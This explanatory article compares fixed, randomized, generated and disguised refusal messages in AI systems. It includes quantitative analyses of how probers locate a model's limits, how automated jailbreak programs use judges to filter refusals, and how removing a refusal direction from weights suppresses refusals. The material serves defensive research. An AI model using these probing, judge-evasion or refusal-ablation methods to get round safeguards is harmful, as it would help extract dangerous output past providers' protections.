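# Randomized and fixed refusal wording in AI systems: effects on probing, trust and auditing

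## What is a refusal message, and where does its wording come from?

A refusal message is the text that an AI system shows when it declines to do what a user asked. Most chatbots and assistants now run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write their replies a word or part of a word at a time. These systems may decline a request because it calls for dangerous instructions or someone's private data, or because it falls outside the job a company has given its chatbot. Some systems use the same sentence every time, while others generate new wording for each refusal. A developer can also have the system pick a sentence at random from a list. The choice matters to ordinary users, to people looking for weak points in the system, and to the researchers and auditors who have to count and reproduce refusals.

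The refusal decision is the system's choice not to do what the user asked, and the refusal wording is the text that announces it. Either can change without the other, though arguments about refusals often treat them as one thing. A company can reword every refusal its chatbot gives without changing which requests the chatbot declines, or retrain the chatbot to decline twice as many requests in the same words. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how language models phrase their refusals, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some replies announce a refusal and then supply the requested material, while others do the reverse. They told their coders to ignore what a reply announced and check only whether it contained what the user had requested.

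### The path of a declined request

In many products, a request first goes through a guard, a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and can block them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one, and its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the process. The guard checks the prompt against all of the developer's policies in parallel. If the prompt breaks one, the guard returns a stored message and discards the model's run. If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer, which the guard also checks. An answer that passes reaches the application unchanged. Otherwise, the guard may replace it with a stored message or mask the sensitive parts.

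The developer writes the stored messages in advance. AWS's *UpdateGuardrail*, a reference page for the guard's settings, requires one message for blocked prompts and another for blocked answers, each up to 500 characters. If the developer enters the same sentence for both, the user can't tell whether the prompt or the answer was blocked. AWS also periodically updates the models behind its filters without any action by the developer, so the guard can start declining different requests while its message stays the same.

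When no guard intervenes, the model may still decline a request. Its developers trained it to refuse certain requests, and it generates the wording of a refusal as it does any other text, rather than retrieving a stored message.

Sometimes a refusal includes no reply from the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lists three forms of refusal: ordinary text from the model, an error code when the input fails a validation check, and a stop signal when a classifier intervenes. In the example of a stop signal in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply is empty, and a reason code (a machine-readable label, separate from the message) identifies the policy area. The signal also includes a short explanation, but Anthropic warns that this text is "not stable" and that developers should display it rather than have software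 parse it. Anthropic also advises developers to write a friendlier message of their own, so the wording a user sees may come from someone who had no part in the decision to refuse.

The user may also see no refusal, because developers can have a declined request passed to another Claude model, which often answers it. The response sent to the developer's software names the model that answered, but the software need not show that name to the user.

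### Why generated refusals vary

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a score to every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

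Suppose that a refusal can open only with "I" or "Sorry", and that "I" scores one point higher. The reply then opens with "I" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5, and almost always close to 0. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a different opening word tends to lead to a different sentence. Two users with the same request can therefore get differently worded refusals, although nobody intended the wording to vary.

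Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is and can alter the order of the additions. This shifts the scores slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Some developers also cannot set the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

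### Four designs

In a harmless example, a visitor asks a public library's chatbot which books a neighbour has on loan, and then asks again. The library does not give out that information. The replies below are invented.

| Design | Source of the words | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | One stored sentence | "I can't help with that request." | "I can't help with that request." |
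| Generated refusal | The model composes each one | "Loan records are private, so I can't look up your neighbour's books." | "Sorry, I can only show you the loans on your own card." |
| Randomized refusal | The system draws from a pool of sentences with one meaning | "I can't help with that request." | "That's a request I'm unable to help with." |
| Disguised refusal | The system produces a harmless reply that looks like an answer | "Your neighbour has two gardening books and a crime novel." | "Two gardening books and a crime novel are on loan." |

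In the disguised case, the titles are made up. The chatbot has declined to consult the record, and its wording hides this. The two generated replies differ in meaning as well as wording, because one gives privacy as a reason and the other only describes what the chatbot can do. A randomized refusal, by definition, varies the phrasing but keeps the meaning the same.

Randomized wording is a standard feature of chatbot software. NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* describes a language for writing guardrails in which a developer can list several sentences under one bot message and the software picks one at random. NVIDIA's examples are greetings, but the same rule would apply to refusals. Google Cloud offers the same feature in Dialogflow, its tool for building chatbots, and recommends writing several variants to make the chatbot "more conversational". Variants written for that purpose may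 not help hide information from someone probing the system.

### How varied real refusals are

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed count, based on 3,200 replies to 200 harmful prompts that they sent to 16 models from six families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen). The 16 consist of 12 distinct models, plus four of those run again with extended reasoning switched on. About two thirds of the prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, and the rest from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

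Their classification comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics concerned with what people do by saying things. Scholars there treat a refusal as a threat to the other person's "face", the self-image that people want others to respect, and they study the apologies and excuses with which speakers soften it. The classification has three layers:

- **Action:** whether the reply delivers all of what the user asked for, a recognizable part of it, or none. Only replies that deliver none go on to the other layers.
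- **Rationale:** the main reason given. A bare refusal gives none. A capacity-based one pleads inability, a policy-based one cites the system's own rules, and an ethics-based one presents the request as harmful, illegal or wrong.
- **Realization:** how the reply puts the refusal into words. It may be explicit ("I won't write that") or leave the user to infer it, and it may carry any of eleven additions, such as an apology, an expression of sympathy, a criticism of the request or an offer of other help.

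Two of the researchers coded 100 replies independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no better than chance), was 1.0 on action, 1.0 on rationale and 0.953 on average across the features of realization. Coders from outside the study might agree less, since these two were also its authors and used a codebook that had been through three rounds of piloting. GPT-5.5, a language model, then labelled all 3,200 replies as a "judge", the term for a program that scores replies. Its agreement with the settled human labels was 0.857 on action and 0.860 on rationale, but lower on some finer features. For "normative suggestion", where a reply recommends a morally better course than the one the user planned, its kappa was 0.585, and a second judge from another company identified only 6 of the 20 cases that the humans had marked. The figures on action and rationale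 therefore deserve more trust than some of those on style.

The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4%, and declined in words in 77%. In the other 2%, the provider's safety filter blocked the exchange and the model returned no message. The share declined in words ranged from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 91.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also depended heavily on the topic, at about 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialized advice.

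Of the worded refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% said the model was unable to comply. GPT-4o and the two Llama models, the oldest in the main comparison, produced more than two thirds of the refusals without a reason. Among the other thirteen entries, only about 9% of refusals gave no reason, and roughly 84% gave an ethical reason.

The same three models also came closest to using a stock phrase. GPT-4o gave 144 bare refusals, and 72% of them were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The model generated this sentence each time, rather than a guard returning a stored message, so generated refusals can be almost as uniform as fixed ones. The newer models' refusals varied more because they addressed the specific request and gave a reason.

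Refusals from nearly all the models share some features. Nine in ten were explicit, and the judge found no hedging. Over half offered help with something else, and 39% went on to provide a safer substitute. Apologies, however, have almost disappeared. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. A list of typical refusal phrases compiled in 2024 would look dated two years later, even if the models declined the same requests.

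A model's style is steady. Li and colleagues collected a second round of replies from 13 of the 16 models, using 262 prompts, 138 of them repeats. The rates at which each model used each feature correlated at 0.977 with those of the first round and differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. They compared rates, not sentences, so the result does not show how often a model changes its exact words when it gets the same prompt again.

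Two refusals can differ only in their wording, or also in the reason they give. "I can't help with that" and "I'm unable to assist with this" differ only in wording. "Our rules don't allow me to share loan records" and "It would be wrong to pry into your neighbour's reading" also shift responsibility for the refusal from the library to the visitor. Randomized wording, properly done, changes only the wording. Much of the research on how people react to refusals instead varies what the refusal says. The user studies that Li and colleagues cite compare a brief denial with a reply that gives an explanation or redirects the user. People prefer the fuller reply, but this does not show that they would notice or mind which of five equivalent brief denials they received.

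### Who reads the message

A user who gets a refusal wants to know that the system has declined, preferably why, and what to do next. This matters most to users with legitimate requests. Li and colleagues' figures provide little information about these users, because the study used only prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe.

An evaluator runs many test requests and reports how many the system declined, so they want refusals that a program can recognize. An auditor checks from outside whether a system behaves as its provider claims, and needs to be able to reproduce a refusal and tell whether it came from a guard or the model.

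A prober is anyone who sends many requests to learn where a system's limits lie, whether to exploit them or to report them. Probers look to refusals for hints about what to try next. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, describe attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request, using the model's earlier replies to guide each new attempt. Providers plan for this kind of traffic. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

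## What does a refusal tell someone who is probing, and does varied wording take it away?

In computer security, an oracle is any part of a system whose responses let an outsider learn the answers to yes-or-no questions, and so work out a secret piece by piece. Designers rarely intend it to be used this way. The response can be an error message, a pause or a dropped connection. A few wrong answers do little to hinder the prober, who can ask again.

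A prober can learn roughly where an AI system's limits lie by sending two nearly identical requests and getting an answer to one and a refusal to the other. Whether varied wording makes this harder depends on what the prober relies on: the fact of the refusal, the reason for it, or a phrase that a program could recognize.

### Login errors and padding errors

Login pages are the simplest precedent. If a page shows "unknown username" for some failed attempts and "incorrect password" for others, a stranger can find out which accounts exist by trying names until the second message appears. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends the same message for both failures. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation, also applies this rule to locked and disabled accounts and to password recovery.

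Identical error messages can still reveal whether a username exists. If the login page checks the password only when the username exists, a failed attempt on a real account takes slightly longer, and a patient attacker can measure the difference. The HTTP status code can also differ even when the error page looks the same. OWASP acknowledges that generic messages may confuse legitimate users and lead them to give up, so the choice of message should depend on how critical the application is. If a page has to give specific messages, limiting repeated attempts can still stop an attacker from testing usernames in bulk.

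The second precedent shows how much a yes-or-no response can give away. Some encryption methods work on blocks of a fixed size, so the sender fills up the last block with padding in a set pattern. The receiver decrypts the message and rejects it if the pattern is wrong. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that an eavesdropper could use this check to read the message without the key, by sending the receiver altered copies of the encrypted text and noting which ones it accepts. Each rejection rules out one possible value for one byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding it takes 128 tries on average. A block of eight bytes takes 1,024 tries on average, even though it has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values.

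The attack doesn't require the receiver to send an error message. One protocol Vaudenay examined simply discards a badly padded message, and he thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still get the one bit needed from that silence. He also considered padding with random filler, which one protocol used. The attack still recovered the last byte of each block, but only that byte.

The designers of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, spent years trying to hide which check a message had failed. Version 1.0 had one alert for bad padding and another for a failed integrity check. The text of version 1.1 called it preferable to send the same alert for both, and a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2006) changed this to a ban on the separate padding alert. Dierks and Rescorla (2008), in *RFC 5246*, the standard for version 1.2, kept the ban. They also required servers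 to take essentially the same time whether or not the padding was correct, because other researchers had used timing to distinguish the two failures. They judged that the remaining timing difference was too small to exploit. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson published an attack that exploited timing in the integrity check.

TLS also limited probing by making padding errors fatal. Whatever alert it sent, the server ended the session at the first wrong guess. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle", which either answers yes or explodes. An attacker facing one has a 1 in 256 chance of getting a byte and a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting two. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is suspending an account after a run of refusals.

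### The decision and the cause

A refusal can reveal both the decision to refuse and which rule, system component or feature of the request caused it. A prober who knows the cause has a better idea of what to change.

Information theory gives a way to measure how much the wording reveals about the cause. Call the cause *C* and the text *R*. The leakage is their mutual information:

*I*(*C*;*R*) = Σ *p*(*c*) *p*(*r*|*c*) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*r*|*c*) / *p*(*r*)]

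The sum runs over all causes *c* and texts *r*. *p*(*r*|*c*) is the probability of a text given a cause, and *p*(*r*) is the text's overall probability. The result, in bits, is the average reduction in the prober's uncertainty about the cause after reading the text.

Suppose the library chatbot refuses a request for one of three equally likely reasons: the request concerns another reader's records, the visitor hasn't logged in, or the question has nothing to do with the library. Before the prober reads the refusal, their uncertainty about the reason is log<sub>2</sub> 3, about 1.58 bits.

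If the system uses one sentence for all three causes, that sentence has probability 1 whatever the cause, so the fraction in the formula is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the leakage is zero. If it draws at random from one shared pool of ten sentences, each sentence has probability 1/10 whatever the cause, so the fraction is again 1 and the leakage zero. If each cause has its own sentence, the text reveals the cause exactly. The fraction is then 1 divided by 1/3, or 3, and the leakage is the full 1.58 bits.

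| Wording, with three equally likely causes | Leakage about the cause |
|---|---|
| One sentence for all causes | 0 bits |
| Random draw from one pool shared by all causes | 0 bits |
| One sentence for two of the causes, another for the third | 0.92 bits |
| A separate sentence for each cause | 1.58 bits |
| Random draw from a separate pool for each cause | 1.58 bits |

The last row matters most for anyone considering randomized refusals. Its wording varies as much as that of the shared pool, but it fully reveals the cause of a refusal because a prober who has seen the pools can tell which one a sentence came from. Sharing the same wording across causes hides the cause, and choosing that wording at random hides nothing more. A developer who only wants to conceal the cause can therefore use one fixed sentence.

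Unlike the fixed sentence, the shared pool leaks information about the cause of a refusal unless every cause draws from it with the same probabilities. Suppose there are two equally likely causes and two sentences, and the first sentence appears 60% of the time under one cause and 40% under the other. A single refusal then leaks only 0.03 bits, but a prober who repeats the same request 100 times and guesses the cause from the sentence that appears more often will be right about 98% of the time. A bias like this could arise by accident, for instance if two teams maintain separate copies of the same list.

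Generated refusals usually reveal more because most of them give a reason, as Li and colleagues found. The stated reason isn't always the real cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that had no part in the decision. But a reason that is only sometimes accurate still helps someone who is probing.

Signals other than the wording can also reveal why a request was refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, used a fixed rule to remove blocks imposed by a provider before scoring, and had a judge identify the models' own refusals from the rest of the record. A prober with the same access can also tell provider blocks from model refusals. Anthropic's reason code likewise identifies a policy area to the developer's software, whatever message the developer then shows. A guard that stops a prompt before the model has written anything will probably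 respond sooner than one that stops a finished answer. A useful leakage calculation therefore has to let *R* stand for everything the prober can observe, including delays and codes.

### Ten answers

Varied wording doesn't hide the decision. Suppose that the library's chatbot renews a loan only if the reader's unpaid fines don't exceed a secret limit, which is a whole number of pence from 1 to 1,024. A prober who can try any amount starts with 513p. If the chatbot renews the loan, the limit is at least 513p; if it refuses, the limit is at most 512p. Either answer rules out half of the possible limits. The prober can keep halving the remaining range this way and find the exact limit after ten answers, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

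Even if the chatbot phrased every refusal differently, the prober would still need ten answers, provided they could tell a refusal from a renewal, because their method uses only the yes or no. Real limits on what an AI system will discuss don't lie along one scale, so ten isn't an estimate of the work involved in probing one.

Randomizing the decision is different. If the chatbot sometimes gives the wrong answer, the prober can no longer discard half of the possibilities each time. Computer scientists have studied this problem for its own sake, and *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) treats the case in which each answer is wrong with a fixed probability *p*, independently of the others. The prober can still find the target by keeping a running estimate of how likely each possibility is. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives the main cost for *n* levels as log<sub>2</sub> *n* divided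 by *I*(*p*), the information that one noisy answer carries:

*I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Information per answer | Answers needed for 1,024 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 |

These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only for very large numbers of levels. A second term, which grows with the certainty required, brings the total to about 24 for 99% certainty at *p* = 0.1.

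At *p* = 0.1, the system refuses one legitimate request in ten and grants one in ten of those it should refuse, while the prober needs only about twice as many questions. Those errors might be tolerable in a system that handles library fines, but not in a guard meant to withhold dangerous instructions.

A more cautious developer would let the system sometimes refuse a legitimate request but never grant a forbidden one. This slows a prober much less than allowing both kinds of error, because every "yes" is true and a single one shows that all lower levels are allowed too. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) connects the number of questions such searches need to the information capacity of a channel whose two kinds of error have different probabilities. With 10% false refusals and no false grants, that capacity is about 0.76 bits per answer. The prober would therefore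 need about 13 answers instead of 10, while the library would turn away one in ten honest readers.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* found that refusal decisions were inconsistent from run to run, so someone probing a real system may already face unintended randomness. If the chance of a refusal rises only from 40% to 60% as a request crosses the limit, the search for the limit takes as long as in the last row of the table. This randomness also hampers auditors and makes the system unpredictable for honest users.

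### When a program reads the refusals

So far we have assumed that the prober recognizes every refusal. A person reading the reply nearly always will, but people who probe AI systems at scale use an automated judge to read most replies. If varied wording confuses the judge, it could protect the system even though a person would still recognize the refusal.

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, built a probabilistic model of this contest. Both work at Keysight Technologies, a company that makes test equipment. In their model, a program produces *N* attempts. A guard checks each reply and replaces any that it considers harmful. The prober's judge then scores what comes back and flags the replies that look like successes, and a person checks up to *K* of the flagged replies by hand. The attack succeeds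 if that person finds at least one reply that is genuinely harmful. Three error rates decide how often this happens:

- *b*, the guard's miss rate: the share of harmful replies that it lets through.
- *a*, the judge's miss rate: the share of genuine successes that it fails to flag.
- *g*, the chance that the judge mistakes a refusal for a success.

The calculation takes the worst case for the defender, in which every attempt would produce a harmful reply if there were no guard. A genuine success then has to get past the guard and catch the judge's attention, which has probability *b*(1 − *a*). The guard stops the other attempts with probability 1 − *b*, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction *g* of the resulting refusals. The share of flagged replies that are genuine is therefore

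*h* = *b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *g*(1 − *b*)]

If the judge recognizes every refusal, *g* is 0 and *h* is 1, so the person needs only one check once the judge has flagged anything. The chance of success in *N* independent attempts is then 1 − [1 − *b*(1 − *a*)]<sup>*N*</sup>. If *g* is above 0, the person may spend all *K* checks on refusals, and for a large number of attempts the chance of success is at most 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

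If a guard misses 5% of harmful replies (*b* = 0.05) and a judge misses 10% of successes (*a* = 0.1), then in 100 attempts the guard lets through about five harmful replies and the judge flags four or five of them. With fixed refusals that the judge always recognizes, the chance that it flags at least one success is 1 − 0.955<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.99.

If the wording misleads the judge, a realistic value for *g*, the share of refusals mistaken for successes, is 0.436. It comes from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in 32 models. Two people labelled 200 replies by hand, and a list of refusal phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals. In 100 attempts, a prober using that list would flag about 41 refusals as successes, along with the four or five real successes, so roughly one flagged reply in ten would be real.

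| Chance *g* that a refusal fools the judge | Upper bound with one check | Upper bound with ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | above 0.99 |
| 0.06 | 0.44 | above 0.99 |
| 0.436 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

In the bottom row, where *g* = 0.9, the judge flags refusals exactly as often as genuine successes, so its flags don't help a prober tell the two apart. The bound for one check is then 0.05, the same as for picking a reply at random. Making refusals harder to recognize can't push a prober below this level. To go further, a defender has to make refusals look more like successes than genuine successes do, as disguised refusals try to.

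The table implies that the prober checks, on average, one flagged reply per genuine success in the top row, about ten at *g* = 0.436, and twenty in the bottom row. The wording makes the prober do more checking for each success but doesn't change the number of harmful replies that get past the guard.

How far randomized wording could raise *g* depends on the judge. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a simple judge that counts a reply as a success if it is at least ten characters long, doesn't begin with a provider's block or error message, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. It costs nothing to run, and the researchers applied it to about 215,000 replies. It can miss implicit refusals, as could the phrase list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, whose misses were mostly replies that declined indirectly. The figure of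 0.436 therefore describes generated refusals that didn't sound like refusals. A pool of plain sentences such as "I can't help with that request" and "I'm unable to assist with this" would hardly produce it, because a list of common refusal phrases already contains most of them.

A prober can also learn the pool of refusal sentences. If the pool holds ten equally likely sentences, a prober will have seen all ten after about 29 refusals on average, and after 20 refusals only about 12% of further refusals will use a sentence they haven't seen. The 100 attempts in the example produce about 95 refusals, so a prober who adds each new sentence to the list will have brought *g* close to zero by the end, without making the judge any worse at spotting real successes.

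Varied wording is even less likely to hide a refusal from a judge that reads for meaning. In the same set of 200 replies, the language model GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 94.0% of the time. That figure covers successes as well as refusals, so it can't be converted directly into a value of *g*, but the row for 0.06 gives a rough idea. With ten checks, the prober is almost certain to succeed. Phrase lists came closer to trained judges in other tests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), they agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier.

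Varied wording helps only to the extent that it keeps the prober from recognizing refusals. The effect could be large if the prober checks replies against a crude, fixed list of phrases. It shrinks as soon as the prober updates the list or uses a language model instead, and it disappears when a person reads the replies.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

In Soosahabi and Namsani's formula, fixed refusals help a prober only because they are easy to discard, so the prober can check only the replies that might be real. The chance of success approaches 1 because every attempt has some chance of getting past the guard and the prober can keep trying. The formula has no term for a prober who learns from one refusal how to write the next request, so it supports a narrower claim than their description of predictable refusals as useful feedback for an automated search.

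Most deployed models refuse many requests before a guard is involved. If only one attempt in ten would have produced a harmful reply without the guard, the chance that the judge flags at least one genuine success in 100 attempts falls from 0.99 under the worst-case assumption to about 0.36.

Soosahabi and Namsani also tested three attack programs against a guard that blocked harmful replies with a plain refusal. The programs obtained verified harmful output for between 6% and 20% of their goals, with up to 50 iterations per goal for two of the programs and 20 rounds for the third. With the average miss rates Soosahabi and Namsani estimated for that guard (0.069) and for one of the judges (0.023), the formula gives about 0.97 for 50 attempts. An upper bound can be higher than the real rate, but this gap is so wide that the 0.99 in the example is a poor guide to how often an attack on a real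 system works.

Part of the gap may come from treating each attempt as a fresh chance. The attempts don't need to be independent, but the chance that the judge flags something must never fall below some fixed level as the search goes on. A prober who keeps varying one failed idea won't meet that condition, and neither will one whose account the provider has closed. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance of success in the example drops from 0.99 to 0.37, even though the refusal wording stays fixed. Opening new accounts would restore some of that chance but would take the prober time or money.

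The guard's errors must also be independent of the judge's, both among harmful replies and among harmless ones. This can fail when both use the same model. In a simulation of 100 attempts against plain blocking, Soosahabi and Namsani used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the guard. The average upper bound on success was at least 0.947 with each of five other judges, but 0.001 when Llama Guard was also the prober's judge. This is probably because the judge failed to recognize the same harmful replies that the guard had let through.

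Checking by hand also has to take a lot of work. The paper's argument does not cover cases where a prober can verify every attempt directly with little effort, such as an attack meant to extract a key that either works or doesn't. That prober doesn't need a judge, and the refusal wording doesn't affect them. Judges matter more when the aim is harmful text, because telling working instructions from plausible but useless ones can take expertise.

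The model covers only one round of attempts, but automated attacks often run many, building each round on the replies that scored best in the last. A refusal that the judge mistook for a success would misdirect later rounds, so the real effect of a high *g* could be larger than the formula implies. The authors think this is likely, but say that showing it would take a more detailed model of how attackers adapt.

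Improving the guard protects more dependably than any change to the wording. With fixed refusals and 100 attempts, cutting the guard's miss rate from 5% to 1% lowers the prober's chance of success from 0.99 to about 0.60, and cutting it to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 0.09. These gains don't depend on the prober having a poor judge, though more attempts will reduce them.

### The missing experiment

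No published experiment appears to have directly tested how varying the wording of refusals affects probing. Such a test would keep one system's refusal decisions the same, compare a fixed sentence with a random draw from a pool of sentences that mean the same thing, and measure how many attempts and checks a prober needs under each. Soosahabi and Namsani's experiments compared plain refusals with disguised ones, which change far more than the phrasing.

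The closest work is Labunets (2026), *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, but it concerns a different threat. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can inspect the model's internal activity as it runs. Earlier researchers found that refusals in many models depend largely on a single direction in this activity, and that removing the direction suppresses them. Labunets asked whether beginning every refusal in the same way makes a model more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

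The reasoning is that if every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, training pushes the model's internal activity in much the same direction each time. More varied openings spread the push over more directions, so removing one direction should do less damage. Labunets measured the spread by "stable rank", roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight. For the first tokens, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals open with the same token and 4 if four opening tokens are equally common.

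To test this, Labunets trained separate copies of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy was trained on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. Labunets stopped training each copy at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions, to compare the copies at similar refusal rates. After Labunets removed the main refusal direction, the copies trained on more varied openings lost less of their tendency to refuse.

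This is evidence for varying the refusals in training data, at least in one small model and against one form of attack. Labunets did not cover attacks that remove several directions and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence. Users may not see the variety either, since in a related analysis of the original model, the refusals in a safety dataset had far more varied openings than the ones the model produced. Adding a pool of refusal sentences to a finished product changes nothing inside the model, so the training result gives no reason to expect that a randomized message would slow down someone probing the model from outside.

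## Do disguised refusals work better than varied ones, and whom do they mislead?

If an attack program has a good judge, the judge will recognize a reworded refusal. A disguised refusal is harder to recognize because it is a harmless reply that looks as if the system had met the request. If the judge scores it as a success, the attack program either stops or bases its next attempts on a useless reply. In published tests, defences of this kind sharply reduced successful attacks, but none of those tests compared them with varied wording. A guard that makes mistakes will also send disguised replies to people with legitimate requests.

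### Three ways to spoil the feedback

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system developed at Columbia University that replaces refusals with fake successes. One language model checks whether the protected model has refused, and if it has, a second model writes a reply that looks like compliance. This second model sees only a short summary of the request's topic, which makes it less likely to write something dangerous. In the paper's examples, the reply agrees to help and then gives a meaningless string of emoji or code that supposedly contains the instructions. A third model stands in for the prober's judge. If it doesn't accept the reply as a real success, its reasons go back to the second model, which tries again until a reply passes or the attempts run out.

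Soosahabi and Namsani's version, which they call contextual misdirection, produces readable text. When the guard flags a reply as harmful, a small model writes one or two agreeable sentences, about 200 words of prose built from the shuffled words of the request, and a follow-up question. The result stays near the topic but contains nothing usable. They also tried asking a model with suppressed refusals to write misleading replies, but some of those replies were actually harmful.

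*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to reword every reply, whether or not it is a refusal, so that the prober's judge will rate it as more harmful than it is. A separate check rejects the rewrite unless it and the original imply each other. Of the methods tested, D-Judge is the most similar to randomized refusal because it aims to change the wording and keep the meaning.

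The rewrites in *D-Judge* preserve the original meaning only loosely, although its developers' summary for general readers describes them as leaving the meaning alone. *D-Judge* instructs the rewriting model to remove warnings, refusals and hedging and to phrase the content as commands, without adding any facts. In one example, the original reply says that some people use file-sharing to download copyrighted material illegally. The rewrite tells the reader to do so, and the equivalence check accepted it. When people compared 100 rewrites with the originals, they judged that 90% of those that passed the check gave the same amount of usable information.

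Swapping "I can't help with that" for "I'm unable to assist" is a much smaller change. Gong and colleagues also built their training data from moderately harmful replies and left out clearly safe ones, which would include plain refusals.

### What the tests found

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on 96 combinations of four attack programs, six models and four sets of harmful requests. On average, it lowered the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain genuinely harmful output, by about 43 percentage points. The largest drop was from 94% to zero, and the rate ended below 5% in half of the combinations.

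ProAct did worst against an attack spread over several turns of conversation. On AIR-Bench, one of the four sets, it cut that attack's success rate against the model Qwen2.5-32B only from 95% to 80%. The main AIR-Bench results also come from a sample of only 100 requests. In that sample, ProAct cut the multi-turn attack's success rate against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS from 89% to 11%, but on the full set of 3,817 requests, the rate fell from the same level to only 30%.

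Zhao and colleagues took their success rates from the attack programs' own reports, but ProAct works by making those programs report false successes. They must have separated the false reports from the real ones, though they don't explain how when they describe the measure.

Soosahabi and Namsani confirmed that the disguised replies were harmless. Two language models reviewed all the remaining successes that the attack programs claimed, and a person settled disagreements. Each program pursued the same 50 harmful goals against two models, an older one called Vicuna and a version of Llama 3 with suppressed refusals.

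| Attack program | Model | Verified successes with plain blocking | Verified successes with misdirection | Disguised replies taken for successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 10 | 0 | 44 |
| GPTFuzz | Llama 3, refusals suppressed | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 5 | 0 | 43 |
| PAIR | Llama 3, refusals suppressed | 5 | 0 | 47 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 3, refusals suppressed | 8 | 0 | 26 |

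Across the six rows, verified successes fell from 41 in 300 to 1 in 300. Results for single rows are less certain, because a split as lopsided as five to zero would occur about 6% of the time even if blocking and misdirection worked equally well.

Gong and colleagues tested D-Judge on 159 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the protected model and five multi-turn attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's original reply, before any rewriting, was harmful when the attack ended. They also tested several rival defences, including ProAct.

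| What the defence did | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3% |
| Paraphrased the user's prompts | 54.6% |
| Replaced refusals with fake successes (ProAct) | 42.4% |
| Blocked harmful content with the best of three guards | 40.4% |
| Reworded every reply, using an untrained model told to make it look more harmful | 12.3% |
| Reworded every reply, using the trained D-Judge model | 8.6% |
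| Paraphrased every reply neutrally | no test |

The experiment in the last row, which would show whether variety alone helps, is missing. The untrained rewriter comes closest, but it isn't a neutral paraphraser because it was told to mislead the judge. Its result shows that most of the benefit comes from telling a model to make replies look more harmful, since special training removes only another 3.7 points. Paraphrasing prompts also removed 3.7 points, but it changes what the protected model reads rather than its replies.

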